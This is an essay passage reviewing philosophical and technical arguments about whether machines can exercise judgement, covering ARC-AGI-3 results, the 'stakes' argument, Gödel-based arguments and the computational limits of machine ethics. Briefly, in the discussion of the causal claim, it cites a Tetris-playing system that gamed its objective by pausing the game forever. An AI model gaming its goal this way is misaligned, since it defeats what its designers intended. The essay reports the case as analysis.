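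The doubtful step is from "nobody can list all the uses of an object" to "no algorithm can find them". Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, yet programs produce new ones every second. To use the engine block, a robot needs a way to propose uses and a way to tell whether they would work. If it has rough ideas of how hard a coconut is and what sharp corners do, it can work out how to crack the coconut on the block without having a complete list of uses. Roli and colleagues can reply that the robot got those ideas from its makers or its data, and that a really new use might require an idea it lacks. That may be true, but how much a robot can do with learned ideas is an empirical question, and the impossibility of a complete list doesn't settle it.

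In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. Listing uses for a candle on request is easier than realising, in the middle of another job, that a candle would work. Similar lists may also have been in the chatbots' training data. The experiment is therefore some evidence against the view that only organisms can come up with uses for objects, but weaker evidence against the view that only organisms can come up with new ones.

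Jaeger, Riedl, Djedovic and colleagues (2024) went further in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, arguing that no algorithm can completely capture how living things find what is relevant. They say an algorithm can solve problems only in a "small world", where somebody has defined the problem and the options, whereas organisms live in a "large world" without such definitions. If another algorithm had to turn the large world into a small one, it would need a small world of its own to work in, and so on without end. Organisms escape this regress, they argue, because they constantly have to build and maintain themselves. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it must eat to survive, so some things are relevant to it before any reasoning starts.

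Whether judgement requires having something at stake, as the bacterium does, is a separate question. The regress can stop without a stake, but something other than explicit problem-solving has to supply the first sense of relevance. Natural selection supplied it for the bacterium, and training supplies it for a network. Jaeger and colleagues might object that the network's sense of relevance is borrowed, since engineers picked the objective and people wrote the text. But a medical student also borrows most of hers from teachers and textbooks, and nobody thinks she is unable to use it. Their conclusion also concerns *complete* capture, and a machine could reach decisions as good as a doctor's without reproducing everything that goes on in a living thing.

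### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith rest their case on mathematics. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which came out in a second edition in 2025, claims that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can model the brain well enough to build it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument from the first edition, and the second keeps its core. In short:

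1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as, among other things, one in which averages lose essential information and the next step depends on much more than the last one or two. This is a problem for machine learning, which generalises from samples. They say that human conversation has no distribution from which anyone could draw adequate training material. They also consider an approximate model inadequate, because its errors grow exponentially. An error of one part in a million that doubles at every step is as large as the quantity itself after 20 steps.

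Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, thinks step 4 confuses the claim that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems with the stronger claim that no *possible* mathematics can. The conclusion requires the stronger claim, which Landgrebe and Smith compare to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But they give no such proof. Most of their evidence concerns existing methods, and the rest consists of the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport also points out that a textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems describes those systems as "algorithmic".

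He also rejects step 2, because two systems can produce the same results by different means, so building a machine that judges well doesn't require copying a brain in detail. AlphaGo, for example, beat Lee Sedol at Go without emulating him. There is also no standard human brain to copy. People's abilities cover a range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

Exponentially growing errors would ruin an attempt to predict what one particular doctor will think an hour from now, but they matter less when the aim is not to copy anyone. Two good doctors who started the morning in nearly the same state of mind would soon be thinking different things too, and both could still write Mary a reasonable prescription.

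Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a machine must act in a world full of complex systems, where inexact predictions aren't good enough. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability that comes with mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that people drive without it, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total. More generally, he argues that every model leaves out most of the world, and that an agent that tried to take everything in would never act. Dennett's robots had the same problem. If acting on a partial picture is unavoidable, people and machines share this limit, and the remaining question is which of them has the better picture.

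Landgrebe and Smith's most testable claim has held up poorly. They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data for a network that could respond appropriately in any given conversation. Chatbots now manage most conversations, though they fail in some. Landgrebe and Smith's examples of failure are missing a pun and answering a cry for help with a routine question, but people make both mistakes too.

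### An unfamiliar game with no instructions

If a computer has to be told what matters, it should fail in an unfamiliar setting where nobody tells it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released a test of this called ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. A player's score depends on whether it finishes and on how its number of actions on each level compares with the median among people who completed that level.

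The best AI score when ARC-AGI-3 was released was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two months later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Proponents of the relevance argument could fairly have cited these results. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that passes information between the model and the game) and 99.9% with another.

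With the Standard harness, the model relies on notes it writes itself to carry information through the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. OpenAI designed these features for its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described their effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of a game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. With Astra, the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points better than Astra's best result without the adapter.

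The Standard harness is in one way the better test of relevance, because the model has to decide which of the things it has noticed will matter later. It plays worse this way than with its memory intact. But the people who set the benchmark's baseline could use their own memories, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they played under. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

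Scores have since risen further. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It gives one score per model and does not identify the harness used. Its score for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which is clearly the adapter result, so none of these scores should be compared with the 62.7%.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. Its notes, a kind of improvised algebra, recorded where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make in what order. In another set-up, where it could write code, it began one maze game with a program for finding its way. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what it saw.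 Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the field, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world.

Astra worked out which coloured shapes mattered and what the goal was without being told, and it needed less experience than most people did. That refutes the claim that a computer can deal only with problems whose goal and relevant features a person has spelled out. It doesn't refute the claim about an open world, because somebody had still built the game. As ARC Prize says, the games are deterministic and their mechanics and goals are closed-ended. There are only a few possible actions, a wrong guess wastes only a move or two, and the player knows that there is a goal to find. Mary's doctor can't try ten prescriptions to see what happens, and no hidden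 rule determines whether her real problem is high blood pressure or too many pills.

Jaeger and colleagues could therefore dismiss the result as a success in a small world. They could dismiss any scored test the same way, but their argument would then make no measurable predictions, even about whether patients do better with a machine's decisions or a doctor's. A version worth testing would predict that machines fall behind people as more of the important facts are ones nobody thought to give the machines.

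Robots meet some of this messiness, but their failures are hard to interpret. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test from November 2026 in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. They had five practice runs at each task and then faced changed rooms and lighting. All nine steered perfectly around packages in a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, seven of them broke a dish at least once after the researchers had told them it was fragile. The robot's grip was poor throughout, so a model that had taken full account of the warning could still have dropped the dish, and the breakages may not show a failure to see what mattered.

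## The case that judgement requires having something at stake

Seven language models broke a dish that researchers had told them was fragile, and none of them had anything to lose by it. Some philosophers think the lack of stakes matters more than the mistake. In their view, a machine that put every dish safely in the rack and matched every decision of the best doctors and judges would still not be exercising judgement, because nothing would be at stake for it.

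### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed this view in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes *reckoning*, which is what computers do, from *judgment*, which is what people do at their best. Reckoning means manipulating representations, such as sentences or images, without understanding what they are about. Computers can be superb at it, and Smith cites medical diagnosis as an example. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he describes judgment as a "seasoned ability for open-minded, deliberative thought".

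Smith's account begins with what he calls registering the world, which means finding objects, properties and relations in it. The world doesn't come already divided up, and even the number of islands in a group depends on how small an outcrop one counts. Mary's doctor can register her as a set of diagnoses or as an independent woman with too many pills. Smith thinks neural networks have learned to register some things well, which is why they succeeded where hand-written logic failed. But in his view, they can't hold the results answerable to the world.

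Smith uses the word "deference" for the attitude that when a representation conflicts with the world, the world has authority. If he seemed to see his coffee cup jump two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that somebody had jostled the desk, because cups don't do that. He might even have to give up the categories he had been using.

Deference requires thinking about a particular thing, not just about whatever fits a description. Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a sympathetic review of the book, quotes Smith's example of a computer that has to copy a file to a USB stick. A trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, and the computer writes the file to the wrong one. The user may not notice either, but she meant *her* stick, and if she finds out she will see that something went wrong. The computer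 had only the description "the stick in the drive", which the new stick also fits. A program could record the stick's serial number, though Smith could answer that this is just a longer description.

A system also needs a reason to check. Smith says that "there have to be stakes", real threats to which the system is vulnerable, and that it must care about what it is thinking about. Instructions can't replace this. People leave children with adults rather than with other children because a child who had allowed a catastrophe might say, "But I did everything you said!" Smith flatly denies that faster processors, more data and better algorithms will bring neural networks up to general human intelligence.

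Lucy Keer, who wrote the review, couldn't tell when Smith was sketching a mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory. The word "stakes" is similarly ambiguous, covering both vulnerability and commitment. Mary's doctor won't have a stroke herself if she prescribes the wrong drugs, but she can still be committed to prescribing the right ones. A doctor terrified of a lawsuit is vulnerable, and may order tests Mary doesn't need. For practical judgement, commitment to the right thing seems to matter more than vulnerability. Smith's side needs a reason to think that only a vulnerable being can be committed to anything.

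### Haugeland's remark

The idea goes back to the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He was writing about what it takes to understand language. To understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader has to know enough about raincoats and bathtubs to tell which was wet. Haugeland thought that understanding some stories also requires a sense of oneself.

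Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes on a paper by Haugeland, retells one of its stories. A friend of Haugeland's kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat and it ran up her trouser leg, so she sheepishly let down her jeans to get it out, and the passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland claimed that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating her embarrassment, and that this takes a self whose dignity can suffer.

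*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) objects that Haugeland hadn't shown that a system must simulate the processes behind such feelings to understand them, and that even if it must, it could do so without having the feelings. A translator who had never felt embarrassed might learn which word to use from a few thousand stories about people who had.

Language models have since made the objection more pressing. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) grants that they can handle the raincoat sentence and appear to meet all of Haugeland's conditions about context and common sense, but he denies that this amounts to understanding. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, he argues that people can make sense of things only because their own lives matter to them. They inherit a past they didn't choose and project themselves into a future that may go badly. On this view, if a language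 model has no such concern, it isn't reading a text, however good its results. The argument supplies the missing connection between vulnerability and commitment, but it depends on accepting Heidegger's account of understanding.

### A life that can go well or badly

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, draw on Aristotle to reach a similar position. They imagine a man who keeps making an excellent omelette while his house burns down. He is good at what they call efficient task-completion, but he lacks "intelligent engagement in activity", which means knowing when, where, how and why to do something, given everything else that is going on. Intelligent engagement also requires working out what one's goals amount to. For example, nobody who sets out to be a good father knows precisely at the start what would count as success.

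Hasselberger and Lott say that people make practical decisions in light of their whole lives. A woman who takes her grandmother for a walk sees the outing as part of their friendship, and sees the friendship alongside her work, her children and the rest of her life. Valuing something, in the human sense, means giving it a place among all these. A car that beeps until everyone has fastened their seat belts operates in accordance with the value of safety, but it doesn't value safety as a parent values the safety of the children in the back. Hasselberger and Lott don't require a machine to work as a brain does, and they take no stand on whether anyone could build a wise machine.

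Groff and Symons argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that a machine without feelings would fall short of full virtue. For Aristotle, full virtue combines practical wisdom with good character, which includes having the right feelings and wanting to act well. They grant, for the sake of argument, that such a machine could *behave* as though it had good character, but they think it would get no further than "nice teenager level". A nice teenager wants to do the right thing but can't always tell when a rule should give way.

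Groff and Symons argue that machine learning can't rank competing considerations except arbitrarily. Suppose someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life, a night's journey away. Some adults would forgive him for going, but a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. Developers could train a system on examples of fairness and of respect for persons, but it would need something else to decide which should take priority in a given case. Adding a third set of examples would raise the same problem.

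This argument depends less on stakes than on the claim that practical wisdom follows no pattern a machine could learn. The regress also depends on the assumption that a system learns each value separately. Developers often train language models on people's verdicts about whole answers instead, and people weigh honesty against kindness in reaching those verdicts. The system may learn the weights badly, but it doesn't first need a separate rule for ranking the values.

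### Acting for the right reasons

A related argument comes from the ethics of war. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, which is close to McDowell's view. The second would apply even if the machines' moral decisions were as good as people's. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, makes this clear and then argues that the second objection is unsound.

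Purves and his co-authors imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by moral reasons, and another who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred. Many people would object to an army deliberately sending such men to fight, even if they killed only people a decent soldier would also have killed. Purves and his co-authors think a machine resembles the sociopath because it can't treat anything as a reason. One theory holds that treating something as a reason requires something like a belief about what counts as a reason, and another that the consideration has to strike the agent as salient. Purves and his colleagues hold that artificial intelligence is capable of neither.

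They see a strong moral reason against using such weapons, but think it could be outweighed if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

### Which claim a test could check

These arguments conflate two claims. The constitutive claim is that a decision made by a system with nothing at stake isn't judgement, however the system behaves. The causal claim is that such a system will behave worse. Lemelin's argument and the second objection of Purves and colleagues are constitutive. Neither implies that a machine will make mistakes, so neither puts a ceiling on how well its decisions turn out, and no test of those decisions could count for or against either argument.

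The causal claim does predict that machines will fail, by accepting absurd readings of a situation without checking them or by following their instructions while something more important goes wrong. Smith's examples suggest both claims. The child in his story lacks an adult's judgement, but people mind because there has been a catastrophe.

Proponents of the causal claim offer rather little evidence for it. Hasselberger and Lott point out that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, would keep playing while the building burned around it. That is true, but its input includes nothing about fires, and a human champion in a sealed room with no smoke alarm would keep playing too. Their other example is a real failure, in which a system meant to master the video game Tetris learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Giving this system more to lose wouldn't have stopped it from pausing, because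 it was already pursuing its goal relentlessly and its designers had given it the wrong goal.

Haugeland's claim about the translator is more definite. Lemelin reports no test of it, but he accepts that language models are now remarkably sensitive to context, and choosing the right word for "sheepish" seems to require that sensitivity. If a model without a self can choose correctly, the causal claim is wrong about this case, and only the constitutive claim is left.

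Groff and Symons rely on invented cases, but these could make a good experiment. The painter Gauguin left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. Some people excuse him because of the paintings, but most of them probably wouldn't if he had been a bad artist. A researcher could change one such detail at a time and see whether a machine's verdicts change when sensible adults' verdicts do. If Groff and Symons are right, the machine's verdicts should be rigid in some cases and conformist in others.

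Some of the best evidence for the causal claim concerns people. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had damage to the front of his brain after an operation for a tumour. Elliot still did very well on intelligence tests, but he felt little and made ruinous decisions about work and money. In the laboratory he could list plenty of sensible ways to handle a social problem, but he said afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do. Purves and colleagues also mention some evidence that psychopaths can recognise moral facts without being moved to act on them.

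Such cases suggest that people judge badly when a brain that normally relies on feelings has to do without them, but they don't show whether a system built without feelings would have the same trouble. AlphaGo played well against Lee Sedol without any feelings about him, but Go gave it a fixed goal, and Elliot's difficulty was in choosing a goal when nothing provided one. To test the causal claim directly on machines, researchers would need to compare two systems with the same knowledge and abilities, only one of which had anything at stake. None of these philosophers offers such a comparison, and it isn't obvious how to make one.

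### Replies

Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who think that what makes something a belief or a desire is what causes it and what it leads to. A functionalist would point out that caring about Mary makes a doctor notice things that affect her, check when something looks odd, and give up an easier plan when it would hurt her. If a machine did all this reliably, in both familiar and unfamiliar cases, the functionalist would say that it cared, or at least that it lacked nothing needed for good judgement. Smith's own account is open to this reply, since checking an impossible observation is something a system can do or fail to do.

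John McCarthy, who had described the frame problem, made a more modest reply in notes for a review of Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986). He wrote that AI rests on the theory that computers can produce intelligent *behaviour*, not on the theory that intelligence is computation. Someone who holds this view can concede the word "understanding" to Haugeland and still expect a machine to make the right decisions.

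Another reply is that training already provides stakes of a kind. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the place "where thought becomes practical", so they must join knowing to wanting. A system that could identify the best option but was no more likely to choose it would fail this requirement. Reinforcement learning meets it by making high-scoring actions more likely. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further, arguing that military robots, which are bound to make mistakes, should be able to interpret blame and respond to it. This ability would serve some of the functions that guilt serves in people.

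Smith could answer that a training score isn't a stake, since nothing good or bad happens to the system when the score changes. This objection is serious for the constitutive claim but matters less for the causal one, because a score can shape behaviour whether or not the system minds. Supporting the causal claim would take evidence that behaviour shaped in this way breaks down where a caring person's wouldn't. The Tetris program is a small example of how that might happen, because its goal covered one thing, while a person who plays Tetris wants several.

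Institutions already accept decisions from people who don't care very much. A hospital will keep a bored radiologist whose readings are accurate. Courts go further and bar judges from cases in which they have a personal stake. Smith would say that a good judge still cares about justice, and no doubt the best ones do, but an appeal court reviews the ruling and the reasons given for it, not how much the judge cared.

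Armies are in the same position. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) notes that soldiers sometimes act for the wrong reasons, and argues that a weapon that cannot do so is morally preferable to soldiers who are only likely to act for the right ones. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses the average human soldier as the standard, and cites a US Army study from the Iraq war in which troops admitted to war crimes or had seen crimes that nobody reported. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, argues that any case against such weapons must outweigh strong moral reasons for developing them. Since Purves and colleagues allow that fewer mistakes could outweigh their objection, much of this dispute depends on how well the machines would perform.

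People who don't care are also a problem for the claim that the limit applies only to machines. In a review of Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser wishes Smith had discussed people who lack judgment, and mentions racism and sexism as possible examples. If commitment to the world is the test, some people fail it, at least some of the time. The test would separate people from machines only if machines could never have such a commitment, and that needs a separate argument.

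Each side thinks the other has assumed this point. A functionalist would say that Smith and Lemelin define judgement to include caring, then refuse to count anything a machine does as evidence of caring. Purves and colleagues seem to do the same when they say that machines can't have the attitudes needed to act on reasons, since a functionalist thinks machines could have them. Lemelin thinks his opponents are mistaken, and calls their approach "additive" because it assumes that adding data, parameters or another component can give understanding to a system that lacks it. In his view, caring changes everything a being does, including how it reads and what it notices, so anyone who lists the functions of caring and builds a machine to perform them has assumed from the start that caring is a set of functions.

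## Gödel, undecidability and the limits of formal reasoning

The dispute about caring depends largely on definitions. Some critics of AI have hoped for a firmer argument, a mathematical proof that people can do things no machine can. They start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so precise that a computer could check any proof. Suppose such a system can express basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that there will then be a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove. (His own proof needed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra condition in 1936.)

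Gödel coded formulas as numbers, which turned claims about proofs into claims about arithmetic. He could then build, for any such system F, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, F could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false. A consistent system can't prove both, so if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G. This is what G states, so G is true. Adding G to F as an axiom makes G provable, but the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

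### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine can therefore equal a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In outline:

1. Suppose a computer could establish exactly the mathematical truths that some mathematician can. These would be the theorems of a formal system F.
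2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. She can therefore establish something that the computer can't, which contradicts step 1.

Step 1 rests on Lucas's view that it is "of the essence of being a machine" to embody a formal system. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage before arguing against him. Most critics accept step 1, at least for computers, and attack step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can usually prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent F can't prove its own consistency. It isn't clear how she could know it either, since F is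 supposed to describe all her mathematical reasoning and she has never seen it written down.

Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. People also often hold inconsistent beliefs, which is another reason to doubt step 2. Lucas replied that people who discover a contradiction treat it as a mistake and correct it. They often do, but a program can also withdraw a claim.

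In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to make the argument work without inspecting F. A mathematician who is sure that her reasoning is sound supposes that she is F. Let F′ be F with this supposition added. She concludes that F′ is sound and hence that its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though it should be able to prove everything she can conclude on that supposition. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from her certainty about her own soundness, and would arise whether or not she is a machine.

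Alan Turing had answered the basic argument before Lucas made it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he granted that any particular machine has limits of this kind, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect has none. He thought people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior when a machine gives one. He also noted that someone who finds a question that one machine gets wrong hasn't beaten all machines, since another might answer it correctly.

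The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that the same kind of argument can be used against people. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, but that doesn't make him less intelligent than they are.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are questions about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle. He favoured the first alternative but didn't claim that his theorem proved it. If the second is true, people may have the same kind of limit as machines.

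### Whether a program will do harm

A limit on choosing what to do would be a better guide to practical judgement, and several papers derive one from the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run for ever on that input. Suppose such a program, A, existed. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses A to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If A outputs yes, D goes into an endless loop, and if A outputs no, D stops. When D receives its own text, A's output is wrong either way, so A can't exist.

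*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) turns this into a moral problem. A villain who claims to have reformed delivers an automatic controller for a railway switch, along with its full source code. She may have hidden instructions in the code that will send a train onto a closed track where people are working when some signal arrives. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it isn't. One choice is clearly right, and the code contains all the information needed to make it.

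Englert and colleagues prove that no program can make the right choice in every case, by showing that a perfect guard could be used to solve the halting problem. Take any program B and any input y. In slightly simplified form, the villain could write this controller:

1. Receive a signal, a string of n binary digits.
2. Simulate the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B has stopped by then, send the train onto the closed track. Otherwise, send it the safe way.

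The controller always finishes quickly, since it simulates only n steps. But some signal will make it kill the workers if and only if B eventually stops. A guard that could classify every controller correctly would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The guard could try every signal in turn and would eventually catch every dangerous controller. But if the controller is safe, the search would never end, and an innocent engineer would never be released.

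The argument also applies outside railways. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe Rice's theorem as a generalisation of Turing's result. The theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never leaking a patient's records. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results like these rule out 100% guarantees of security.

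Undecidability results rule out a general method for guaranteeing that a program is safe, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, especially if its author wrote it to make that easy. Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of autonomous systems supply a proof that a computer can check. A guard could then refuse to install any controller that came without one. The guard would reject some safe controllers, which counts as failure in the thought experiment but would be sensible on a real railway.

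Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. A villain could write a controller that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and kills the workers if it finds one. To declare this controller safe, the guard would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians failed to do for well over 250 years. People would escape the limit only if they had an insight that no program could match, and Lucas and Penrose didn't establish that people have one.

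*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) overlooks this. It argues that a moral agent must reach a new decision in time in every situation, and that nobody can be certain a machine always will, because of the halting problem. But engineers can make a program stop by giving it a time limit and a default action. The paper doesn't count letting earlier plans continue as acting morally, so a default might not meet its standard. By that standard, a doctor who runs out of time and leaves Mary's prescription unchanged for another week isn't a moral agent either.

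*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) is the most careful attempt to prove a difference between human and machine reasoning. It proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it may answer "don't know". A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every case that a person can provably solve.

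In the simplest version, a program calls the system to predict whether the program itself will stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate system can't answer yes, because the program would then run for ever. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, while the system has to abstain. Its developers could train a successor to handle this program, but the same kind of program could then be built around the successor. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking programs for harmful behaviour, and to systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

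This asymmetry is real, but it is between the system and any other reasoner, human or machine. The short proof assumes that the system is accurate, and a second computer could make the same assumption and write the same proof. The system is in Lucas's position with Whiteley's sentence, and every other reasoner is in the position of his readers. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than every AI system, and they allow that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting cases.

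*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar argument to conclude that every language model must sometimes make things up. Roughly, the argument lists all the models, pairs each with a different question, and defines the correct answer to that question as something other than what the model would say. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. The same argument would apply to a list of doctors, and it doesn't show how often models fail on questions that people want answered.

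In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) derives limits for language models from incompleteness, then considers the objection that people are finite too. He concedes that the objection is correct "in its essential spirit", and that if human mathematical reasoning is a finite formal system, the same limits apply to it. His draft hasn't been peer reviewed and wrongly treats provability as something a program can always decide, but the concession doesn't depend on his proof.

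### The cost of exact moral calculation

A program that can answer a question in principle may still take too long to do so. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asked how many steps a machine would need to do exactly what each of the main ethical theories requires. He found intractable problems under all of them, and some problems that no program can solve.

| Theory | What the machine must do | Where the difficulty arises |
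|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Find the act with the best outcome | Combinations of actions, uncertain causes, changing situations that it can only partly observe |
| Deontology | Follow moral rules or duties | General rules, other people's strategies, logic, the meaning of moral terms |
| Virtue ethics | Learn good conduct from experience | The examples and computation that learning takes |

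Combining actions quickly multiplies the plans a machine must check, even if, as Stenseke assumes, it has an "oracle" that instantly reports how good the outcome of any plan would be. Choosing the best of n single actions takes only n queries. If actions can be combined, there are 2^n − 1 plans, and if their order matters too, the number grows even faster, in proportion to n factorial. Four actions give 15 plans, or 64 if order matters. Mary's ten drugs give 1,023 possible prescriptions, or 9,864,100 ways of starting some or all of them one at a time. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need more than 36 years for 60 options and more than 37,000 years for 70.

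The machine can't safely skip any plan, because actions interact and, in the worst case, the plan it skips is the best one. Some other bounds in this field are less secure because they depend on conjectures. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had disproved one of these conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Disproving the hypothesis would not change the number of plans.

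Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and the same reasoning applies to people if brains are computers of any ordinary kind. Computer scientists widely accept that a problem that takes exponential time on one reasonable type of computer won't be easy on another, neural networks included. Stenseke suggests using his results to work out what an ethical theory can reasonably require of people.

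In practice, neither people nor machines need the exact optimum. Mary's doctor considers perhaps half a dozen prescriptions, while a computer with the oracle could compare all 1,023 in a moment. But neither the doctor nor the computer has the oracle, which would have to provide a measure of how good each prescription would be for Mary in particular. Stenseke's calculation takes this information as given.

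### Machines and mathematical insight

If discovering proofs took an insight that no program could have, programs should be bad at research mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argued for the more careful prediction that settling open questions would remain hard for computers. They thought it would be hard for essentially the same reason it is hard for people, which is that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. They added that AI's successes so far had come from brute-force search and concerned statements that a large enough finite search could confirm.

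Machines have improved a great deal since then, though OpenAI's record on open questions began badly. In October 2025, one of its managers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the person who maintains a list of Erdős's problems had missed.

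A year later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of new results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Only 21% are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs, which don't fit Dean and Naibo's description of what AI had managed before. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is far too little for a blind search through possible proofs.

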